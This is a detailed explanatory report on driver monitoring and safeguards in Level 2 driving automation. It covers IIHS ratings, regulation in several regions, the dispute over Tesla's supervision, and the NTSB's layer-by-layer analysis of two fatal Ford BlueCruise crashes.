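|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The car has started two kinds of alert, such as a chime and a message | 310 m |
| 20 seconds | It has added a third kind or begun to slow down | 630 m |
| 35 seconds | It has begun an emergency slowdown | 1.1 km |

The car should also call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive. Several kinds of alert work better than one because a driver who is looking down may miss a message but feel the brakes pulse.

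Cars vary considerably in how quickly they alert the driver and intervene. In the IIHS tests, the Teammate system in the Lexus LS gave audible and visual alerts after 4 seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. One Nissan system started its alerts at about 6 seconds but did not pulse the brakes until about 21, just missing the 20-second mark. Seven of the 14 systems did not give two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels almost half a kilometre.

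Euro NCAP's sequence is much faster. The car gives a distraction warning after the driver has looked away for 3 to 4 seconds, and may class the driver as unresponsive if they do not look back at the road within another 3 seconds. It then gives a different warning, and an emergency function must begin within 5 seconds of that warning, about 12 seconds after the driver first looked away. The function keeps the car in its lane and slows it to a stop or below 10 km/h, possibly after moving to a slower lane or the shoulder. Carmakers can leave this function out, since it earns only 2 of the 25 points for driver monitoring.

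Stopping sooner limits how far an unconscious driver travels, but it also makes a false alarm more harmful. If a car misreads the driver's eyes and stops in a live highway lane, it becomes a stationary obstacle like the one in the night scene. This risk is a good reason to give several warnings before stopping. Even the fastest of these warning sequences starts after the two and a half seconds available in that scene, so they protect mainly against long lapses.

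### How carmakers scored

In March 2024, IIHS rated one of the 14 systems acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal (those in the GMC Sierra and the Nissan Ariya), eleven poor and none good. These appear to be the latest ratings, because IIHS (2026) lists no new round among its announcements from May to October 2026, but many of the cars have had software updates since. When rated, the two Tesla systems were already running software older than the company's December 2023 recall.

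No system passed every driver-monitoring test. Ford's systems came very close and met all the requirements for reminders, but were still rated poor because IIHS also scores emergency procedures, driver involvement and the use of other safety features. Only General Motors' Super Cruise met all the emergency requirements. Three systems took no emergency action when the driver ignored repeated warnings.

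For each requirement, at least one system did well, so IIHS president David Harkey argued that the fixes were readily available, some through software alone. But the ratings record only whether a car has certain safeguards, so they do not show that drivers of better-rated cars pay more attention or crash less.

Drivers also adapt to safeguards. In the Tesla trial, warnings escalated less often as drivers learned to respond in time, even though they became less attentive. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS, who led the study, concluded that escalating alerts are very effective at changing behaviour, but that designers need to make sure the alerts lead drivers to pay attention. Drivers could adapt to cameras too, since one who learns that looking ahead for two seconds clears the count may look up for only two seconds at a time. This would still be better than nudging the wheel, because the driver might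 notice something on the road.

### Letting the driver steer too

Another approach is to give the driver something to do. With cooperative steering, the driver can move the car within its lane, for example away from a wide truck, without switching off lane centring. In other cars, steering switches it off.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford and Nissan/Infiniti systems allowed some manual steering, called cooperative steering, while General Motors and Tesla systems did not. Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. When the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, owners with cooperative steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel.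 When the pickup had been weaving, they were 48% less likely.

Each group contained one system that required hands on the wheel and one that allowed hands-free driving, so hands-free design alone is unlikely to account for the difference. But people who buy Fords may differ from people who buy Teslas, and Mueller said there could be many reasons. People may also react differently when a trailer swerves towards them than they say they would after watching a video.

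Most owners believed that their system stayed on when they steered, whether or not it did. They were therefore probably not avoiding steering because reactivating the system is a nuisance, as Mueller suggested drivers may do, although they may have picked up the habit of not steering without thinking about it.

After a driver steers, Super Cruise resumes lane centring only once the car is back in the middle of the lane and the driver has stopped steering, and even then there may be a delay. A driver who mistakenly thinks lane centring never stopped could let go of the wheel too early. Cooperative steering avoids this problem and causes little annoyance, so it seems worth adopting even though the evidence comes from surveys. Its main drawback is that drivers may become less sure how much of the steering they are doing.

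### Hands on the wheel, lockouts and limits

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel saves the time it takes to reach for it, but the evidence that it keeps them attentive is weak. More than a quarter of the test-track drivers crashed even though reminders had kept their hands on the wheel. Volvo's Pilot Assist also required hands on the wheel, yet its third group of drivers spent about a third of their time on other activities. How much the rule annoys drivers depends on the sensor, and one unnecessary warning every six miles is enough to teach them to silence warnings without thinking.

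A lockout penalizes drivers for ignoring warnings. The Tesla driver who was locked out 12 times was evidently not deterred by losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip. The other thirteen drivers had only four lockouts in total, but they may have avoided more by learning when to nudge the wheel.

Lockouts might also make people stop using the automation. This matters less than it would for AEB. Crash records have not shown that partial automation makes driving safer than AEB alone, so the driver mainly loses convenience. The exception is a drowsy driver, who still has to drive home after losing lane centring. It would be worse if drivers disabled the monitor than if they stopped using the automation, so Euro NCAP requires the monitor to be on at the start of every journey and does not allow drivers to switch it off with one quick press.

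Designers can also limit where and how fast the system works. Restricting it to highways removes pedestrians and junctions, but not the stopped car on the dark road. Limiting the system's speed would address that case. At 50 mph, the car in the night scene needs about 36 metres to stop and has 114 metres to spare, which gives the driver or the machine just over five seconds to react, twice as long as at 70. However, few drivers would use a highway feature that did not keep up with traffic, and those who switched it off could still drive at 70 themselves.

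According to China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*, the Chinese government wanted its draft standard to curb marketing terms such as "zero takeover", which might lead drivers to lower their guard. ETSC wants similar action in Europe against names like "Full Self-Driving". The argument is plausible, but the IIHS survey suggests that a name has little effect by itself. Many participants misunderstood what happened when they turned the wheel, even though they used their systems regularly.

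### The rules in late 2026

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which correspond to Level 2. It entered into force on 30 September 2024, according to CLEPA, the European suppliers' association. Under the UN text, drivers remain responsible at all times and "shall permanently monitor the environment and vehicle/system performance".

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed amendments that would let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation. On motorways, drivers could take their hands off the wheel as long as the monitoring system detected that they were looking ahead. According to minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the improved monitoring rules but said that the new permissions might bring these systems too close to automated driving. The working party sent the draft to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization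 of Vehicle Regulations, and ETSC expected the EU to then incorporate it into its approval rules.

A separate proposal from April 2026 would amend an existing version of the regulation to let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists it as under formal review. Both changes replace a check on the driver's hands with a check on the eyes. This is reasonable for detecting distraction, but drivers whose hands are off the wheel need extra time to take hold of it.

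The EU has also made distraction warnings compulsory, for new models since 2024 and for all new cars since July 2026. The warnings rely on the driver's gaze and are required during manual driving as well as partial automation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), the World Forum has since voted 35 to 0 to adopt a UN regulation based on the EU's.

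The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop one with SAE International. NHTSA later told the board that SAE had shown little interest but that the agency had the expertise to proceed alone, and it presented early research results in November 2025. NHTSA had made no regulatory progress by March 2026, when the NTSB replaced its request with a more specific one. The board now wants NHTSA to require monitors on all new Level 2 cars that warn about accumulated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and give more than one kind of alert, soon enough to keep glances short. The NTSB can only recommend these changes.

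NHTSA's 2013 guidelines for built-in screens recommend that no single glance at the screen last more than 2 seconds. The guidelines address screen design, so they do not require cars to detect longer glances.

China published a draft standard for combined driver-assistance systems in September 2025. Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) carried the official announcement of the final, mandatory version in July 2026. The standard, GB 47955—2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets separate requirements for systems that stay in one lane, systems that change lanes and systems that follow a navigation route, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. Regulators will check the systems through track tests, road trials and documents. About 70% of new passenger cars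 sold in China in 2026 have combined driver-assistance functions.

Gasgoo's *Draft for approval of mandatory national standard for safety requirements* reports that the version of China's driver-assistance standard sent for approval required continuous detection of hands off the wheel and eyes off the road, with graded warnings. Yicai Global's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* reports that the earlier public draft would have locked drivers who ignored the warnings out of the system for at least 30 minutes. A fixed lockout is stricter than a ban for the rest of the trip if the driver has nearly arrived, but more lenient if hours of driving remain.

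### The dispute over Tesla's supervision

While regulators were adding requirements, Tesla was promising drivers fewer interruptions. In 2025, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to the company about a function that would suggest using FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. Topka asked what sensors it would use and how Tesla reconciled it with manuals that tell drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. NHTSA was concerned that the prompt would encourage people to use FSD just when they were unable to supervise it, and would imply that the car could drive without their supervision.

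Topka also cited two public statements from August 2025 by Tesla or its representatives, one that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and another that the system was moving towards fewer "nags". The second is easier to defend. If half of the old wheel-based warnings went to drivers who were already holding the wheel, removing those warnings would not reduce supervision. The first describes a change in the driver's job, but Level 2 requires the driver's full attention however good the software is.

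Lane centring would also keep a driver who is falling asleep from drifting off the road for a while, but offering automation to a tired driver who can still choose to stop may make it easier to continue the journey, and watching a machine is duller than steering. Euro NCAP accepts switching on adaptive cruise control and lane centring as a response to sleep or microsleep, alongside an urgent warning, when the driver has already fallen asleep. For drowsiness, it lets the navigation system suggest a rest area in place of the usual warning, which seems the better prompt.

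Musk went further in December 2025, when he said on X that FSD would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most US states ban texting at the wheel. A more basic problem is that the car would have to decide when the traffic was safe enough. In the night scene, the perception system has missed the stopped car and classed the lane as clear. If the monitor allows phone use whenever the system classes the lane as clear, the driver could be looking at a phone during the failure they are there to catch. The same perception error would then cause both the car and the driver to fail.

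In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the US transportation secretary about drivers who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos NBC News had identified, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA knew of such videos and whether it had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed, in poor visibility, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to defeat the camera.

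Forty-three videos cannot show how common sleeping is among the drivers of millions of cars, because people film what is unusual, some clips may be staged, and nobody films a driver whom the alarm has just woken. But one genuine case is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. If a driver sleeps for a minute at highway speed and the car neither wakes them nor slows down, it has missed every deadline in the IIHS sequence.

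Tesla says both Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, and in 2023 it recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. NHTSA can press for another recall if it finds a safety defect. But it has no performance standard to test Tesla's monitor against, so it would have to show a defect using crashes, complaints and its own experiments.

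## Two BlueCruise crashes, layer by layer

On separate nights in early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles on US highways at more than 70 mph. BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, was steering each car and holding its speed in hands-free mode. AEB, forward collision warning and a camera that monitored the driver were also on in both cars. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or swerved before impact. The NTSB recovered data from both cars that show what most of these safeguards were doing in the final seconds.

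The San Antonio crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February. A 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 and following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane of a straight, dry, lit stretch of road, clearly visible from about 400 metres away. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and the Honda's driver died. Investigators could not determine why he had stopped, but his blood alcohol was nearly four times the Texas legal limit. The Ford driver told police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all".

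The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March in a work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Ford driven by a 23-year-old woman hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and pushed it into the Prius. The Prius driver, who was standing outside, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out, both died.

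| Layer | What it should have done | What it did | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Slow down for the stopped vehicle | Held about 75 mph in San Antonio and 72 mph in Philadelphia | Above 65 mph, it ignores vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving |
| AEB | Brake hard before impact | Did not brake | It detected no hazard in San Antonio, and in Philadelphia the sensors detected the Elantra too late and with too little confidence |
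| Forward collision warning | Alert the driver in time to react | Requested an alert in the last 0.2 seconds in Philadelphia; left no record in San Antonio, where the driver recalled no alert | In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the Elantra too late |
| Driver monitoring | Bring the driver's eyes back to the road and keep them there | Gave its last alert 8 seconds before impact in San Antonio and 26 seconds before in Philadelphia, then rated both drivers attentive | Brief glances at the road reset its timer, and it could not tell a phone from the road behind it |
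| Driver | Notice the stopped vehicle, then brake or steer | Did neither | Looking at the navigation screen in San Antonio; alcohol, speed and probably a phone in Philadelphia |

### One cause behind three layers

Cruise control, AEB and collision warning all rely on the same forward camera and radars, which have difficulty distinguishing a stopped vehicle from a bridge or other fixed structure, especially in the dark. A stopped vehicle on a dark highway can therefore cause all three to fail, a common-cause failure.

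Cruise control worked as Ford had designed it to. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, but between 65 and 80 mph cruise control does not respond to a vehicle stopped in the lane. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but it does not mention this lack of response to stopped vehicles at these speeds.

AEB acts only when the combined radar and camera data reach a confidence score of 5, the highest on a scale from 0 to 5. The Philadelphia car's records cover the last two seconds before impact. At first they show a moving vehicle about 71 metres ahead and off to the right, probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra. For the next second or so they show no vehicle in the lane. The Elantra appears only 0.4 seconds before impact, as a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence score of 0. The camera software never detected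 a threat, so the NTSB concluded this late detection most likely came from radar alone.

A lower confidence threshold for AEB would have made little difference, because the sensors detected the Elantra too late. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the Elantra, the two would still have collided at about 64 mph. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking about 75 metres away, or 2.3 seconds before impact.

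The forward camera captured the Elantra. In a still image from one second before impact, investigators could make out the car about 30 metres ahead and what looked like a person standing beside it. They knew what to look for and had time to study the image, whereas the software had to recognise the car at once. But the image suggests that the software failed to interpret what it received and that the camera was not simply blinded.

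The San Antonio crash left less evidence because the module that stores sensor data recorded nothing about it. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power caused the gap, but police video shows the Ford's hazard lights flashing after the crash. Another module recorded that AEB was on and that the car never sent a braking request. Nobody knows whether the radar detected the Honda. The explanation for San Antonio therefore rests partly on Ford's account of its design and on what happened in Philadelphia.

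Safety ratings revealed little about this weakness. The Mach-E did well in the AEB tests that applied when Ford built these cars, but the tests with a stationary vehicle only covered speeds up to 25 mph in the United States and about 50 mph in Europe.

### Six glances in San Antonio

The driver-monitoring camera recorded where the San Antonio driver looked in the last five seconds before the crash. The distances in the table assume a constant speed of 74.7 mph.

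| Time before impact | Where he looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 seconds | Centre screen | 1.4 seconds | 167 m |
| 3.6 seconds | Road | 0.4 seconds | 120 m |
| 3.2 seconds | Centre screen | 1.6 seconds | 107 m |
| 1.6 seconds | Road | 0.4 seconds | 53 m |
| 1.2 seconds | Centre screen | 1.0 second | 40 m |
| 0.2 seconds | Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 m |

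He looked at the road for 1 second out of 5. (Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds in total, but only the longer figure fits the sequence it lists.)

The monitor normally resets its five-second timer whenever it detects the driver facing the road for at least 0.2 seconds. In this sequence, the timer never passed 1.6 seconds, and the monitor classified the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence. Under the same rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this for an entire trip without triggering an alert, despite looking away 96% of the time.

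Such short looks may not be enough to notice a stopped car, especially on a quiet road where the driver doesn't expect one. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in which people briefly viewed driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. The San Antonio driver also had to work out that the car ahead was stationary, mainly from how quickly it grew in his view, which is hard to judge in 0.4 seconds.

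The monitor had worked better earlier, alerting the driver to long looks away 29 and 8 seconds before impact. At the second alert, the Honda was about 267 metres ahead. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to respond and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would have needed 163 metres to stop, so the alert came early enough if he had looked up and kept looking until he understood what was ahead. He must have looked back at the road at some point, because the alerts did not escalate, but in the last five seconds he was again looking mostly at the screen.

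The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds of the last 30. The lower figure seems slightly too high, because most of the look that triggered the first alert came before those 30 seconds began. Counting only the time he looked away within the 30 seconds gives at least 10 seconds. Even so, a monitor that added up short glances, as Euro NCAP's criteria require, might have warned him again, provided he had not looked ahead long enough between glances to reset its count.

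### A phone in the line of sight

In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver's gaze as on the front windshield throughout the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. It also saved one picture, taken two seconds before impact, that shows her facing forward with her eyes open and her forearms apparently resting on the steering wheel. She holds a dark, straight-edged object in her left hand, barely visible at the top of the frame, with her thumb wrapped around the side facing her.

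Investigators recreated the scene in another Mach-E. They set the seat and steering column to match the picture and asked a volunteer to look at markers on and just below the windshield, and at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The monitor correctly classified glances just below the windshield as off the road. But whenever the volunteer looked at the phone, held upright or sideways, the monitor recorded "Front Windshield".

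The camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver, so it can estimate where her eyes point but cannot see what lies between the wheel and the windshield. A phone held there is in almost the same direction as the road, so the monitor can measure the driver's gaze accurately and still misidentify what she is looking at. A camera that recognised the phone, or the way she was holding her hands, would provide a partly separate check.

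The test shows only that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert. Phone records show a five-second outgoing call nine minutes before the crash and no call or text at the time of impact. Investigators never examined the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app. The NTSB calls phone use likely, which is reasonable given the picture and her lack of reaction.

### Alcohol and speed

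A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found alcohol in the Philadelphia driver's blood serum. The NTSB divided the result by 1.2 to convert it to a whole-blood level, then added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash. It estimated her level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, compared with Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08. A separate test found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but the sampling time was not recorded, so the result could not show how much the drug had affected her.

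None of the car's safeguards checked for alcohol. The monitor detects only distraction. Ford has a separate function for drowsiness, but it looks for irregular steering by the driver, so it doesn't work while BlueCruise is steering.

The car's speed made both its systems and its driver less able to prevent the crash. At 45 mph, cruise control's rule about stationary vehicles would not have applied, and the car would have been within the speed range at which the Mach-E's AEB had performed well in tests. The NTSB calculated that the road allowed a clear view of the Elantra from at least 160 metres. With the same response time and braking as before, a driver would have needed 156 metres to stop from 72 mph, leaving 4 metres to spare, but only 79 metres from 45 mph.

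BlueCruise nevertheless held 72 mph in the work zone. Ford offers an optional cruise control feature, Intelligent ACC, that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it. Drivers can also set Intelligent ACC to go up to 20 mph over the limit, so even with it on, the Ford could have approached the stopped cars at 65 mph.

The NTSB (2026) announced that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes. The evidence is stronger in San Antonio, where the driver had owned the car since it was new, had driven it almost 12,000 miles and looked back at the screen after two alerts. In Philadelphia, investigators could not establish how well the driver knew BlueCruise. A drunk driver might also use a phone in a car without automation, and sober drivers glance at navigation screens while steering. Overreliance is a plausible explanation for both crashes,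 but neither case shows what the driver would have done without BlueCruise.

### The drivers just ahead

Shortly before each crash, another driver had avoided the stopped vehicles. In San Antonio, a woman in a Chevrolet Cruze came upon the Honda in her lane and moved to the right, faster than usual but without jerking the wheel. In her mirror, she saw the Ford hit the Honda 5 to 15 seconds later, by her varying estimates. Her car had no cruise control, so she had been controlling her speed herself.

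In Philadelphia, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved around the Elantra and the Prius, then lost control and hit the barriers. She was uninjured. The driver of a Toyota Corolla in the next lane also noticed a stopped car with its hazard lights on before the impact pushed the vehicles into his path.

These accounts suggest that an attentive person could recognise the hazard in time to act, but they also show that recognising it may not be enough. The Genesis driver avoided one crash but had another, and her swerve may have revealed the Elantra to the Ford driver very late. The car's records do not go back far enough to show when she changed lanes.

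This is not a controlled comparison between people and machines. The Cruze driver, who estimated her speed at 65 to 70 mph, was preparing to take the next exit, which may have made her more alert. Nobody knows how fast the Genesis was going before it swerved, or whether its driver was distracted. More important, anyone who passes a stopped vehicle just before a crash must have avoided it, or they would have been the one who crashed. A fair comparison would need many drivers, with and without BlueCruise, approaching similar vehicles at similar speeds.

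### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. It listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as one in Philadelphia. During the investigation, Ford said it believed its caution about false detections was consistent with the industry's.

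In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to change BlueCruise in new vehicles so that AEB has to be on and Intelligent ACC uses speed margins suited to the system's abilities and the road. It also asked Ford to make the driver-monitoring changes that the NTSB wants NHTSA to require in all new Level 2 cars, such as adding up short glances. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines for all carmakers, including rules for keeping safety functions on together and maximum speeds for Level 2 systems. BlueCruise currently works at up to 113 mph when the driver's hands are on the wheel.

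Drivers can now use BlueCruise with AEB switched off, and requiring AEB would fix that. But AEB was already on in both crashes, so this change would not have prevented either. A strict speed limit would probably have helped in Philadelphia by giving both the driver and the system more time. In San Antonio, the car was only 5 mph over the limit, so better driver monitoring seems the more relevant of the proposed changes.

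The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, by 13 July. It told Ford that replies are public and that it would treat a reply marked confidential as no response.

A federal standard for AEB, due to apply to most new cars from September 2029, addresses the braking failure more directly. It requires cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, AEB must activate, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow the car. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62. It cites an analysis of US crash data by Doecke and colleagues (2020) that puts the chance of serious or fatal injury at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39. Even braking too late to avoid a crash could therefore save lives, if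 the sensors recognise the vehicle.

NHTSA opened its own defect investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024, after these two crashes. In January 2025, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. The NTSB's recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, so a recall would be the main way to require changes to cars already on the road.

### What two crashes leave out

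The NTSB investigated these crashes only because cruise control, AEB and the driver all failed to stop the car. The two cases can show how the layers fail together, but not how often they succeed. The crashes would look the same whether BlueCruise and its drivers together missed one stopped vehicle in a hundred or one in a million.

The count of failures is also incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators contacted the company. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learns of most of its crashes from data its cars transmit, but Ford's data programmes do not transmit whether the airbags have deployed. The difference between the two totals therefore partly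 reflects how each company finds out about crashes.

The NTSB wants NHTSA to require cars to notify their makers of such crashes and to record what their Level 2 systems were doing. The NTSB has sought better crash data from these systems since 2017, but in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such a recording rule.

Crash data alone would still leave out the cases where the safeguards worked, but Ford already has some ways to study them. In a limited number of randomly selected cars, one of its programmes records distraction alerts and whether the driver's eyes are on the road. The monitoring module in each car also saves data when AEB activates or the driver brakes suddenly while BlueCruise is on. It may therefore hold records of some crashes that a driver or AEB prevented, though Ford would have to collect them from cars that never crashed.
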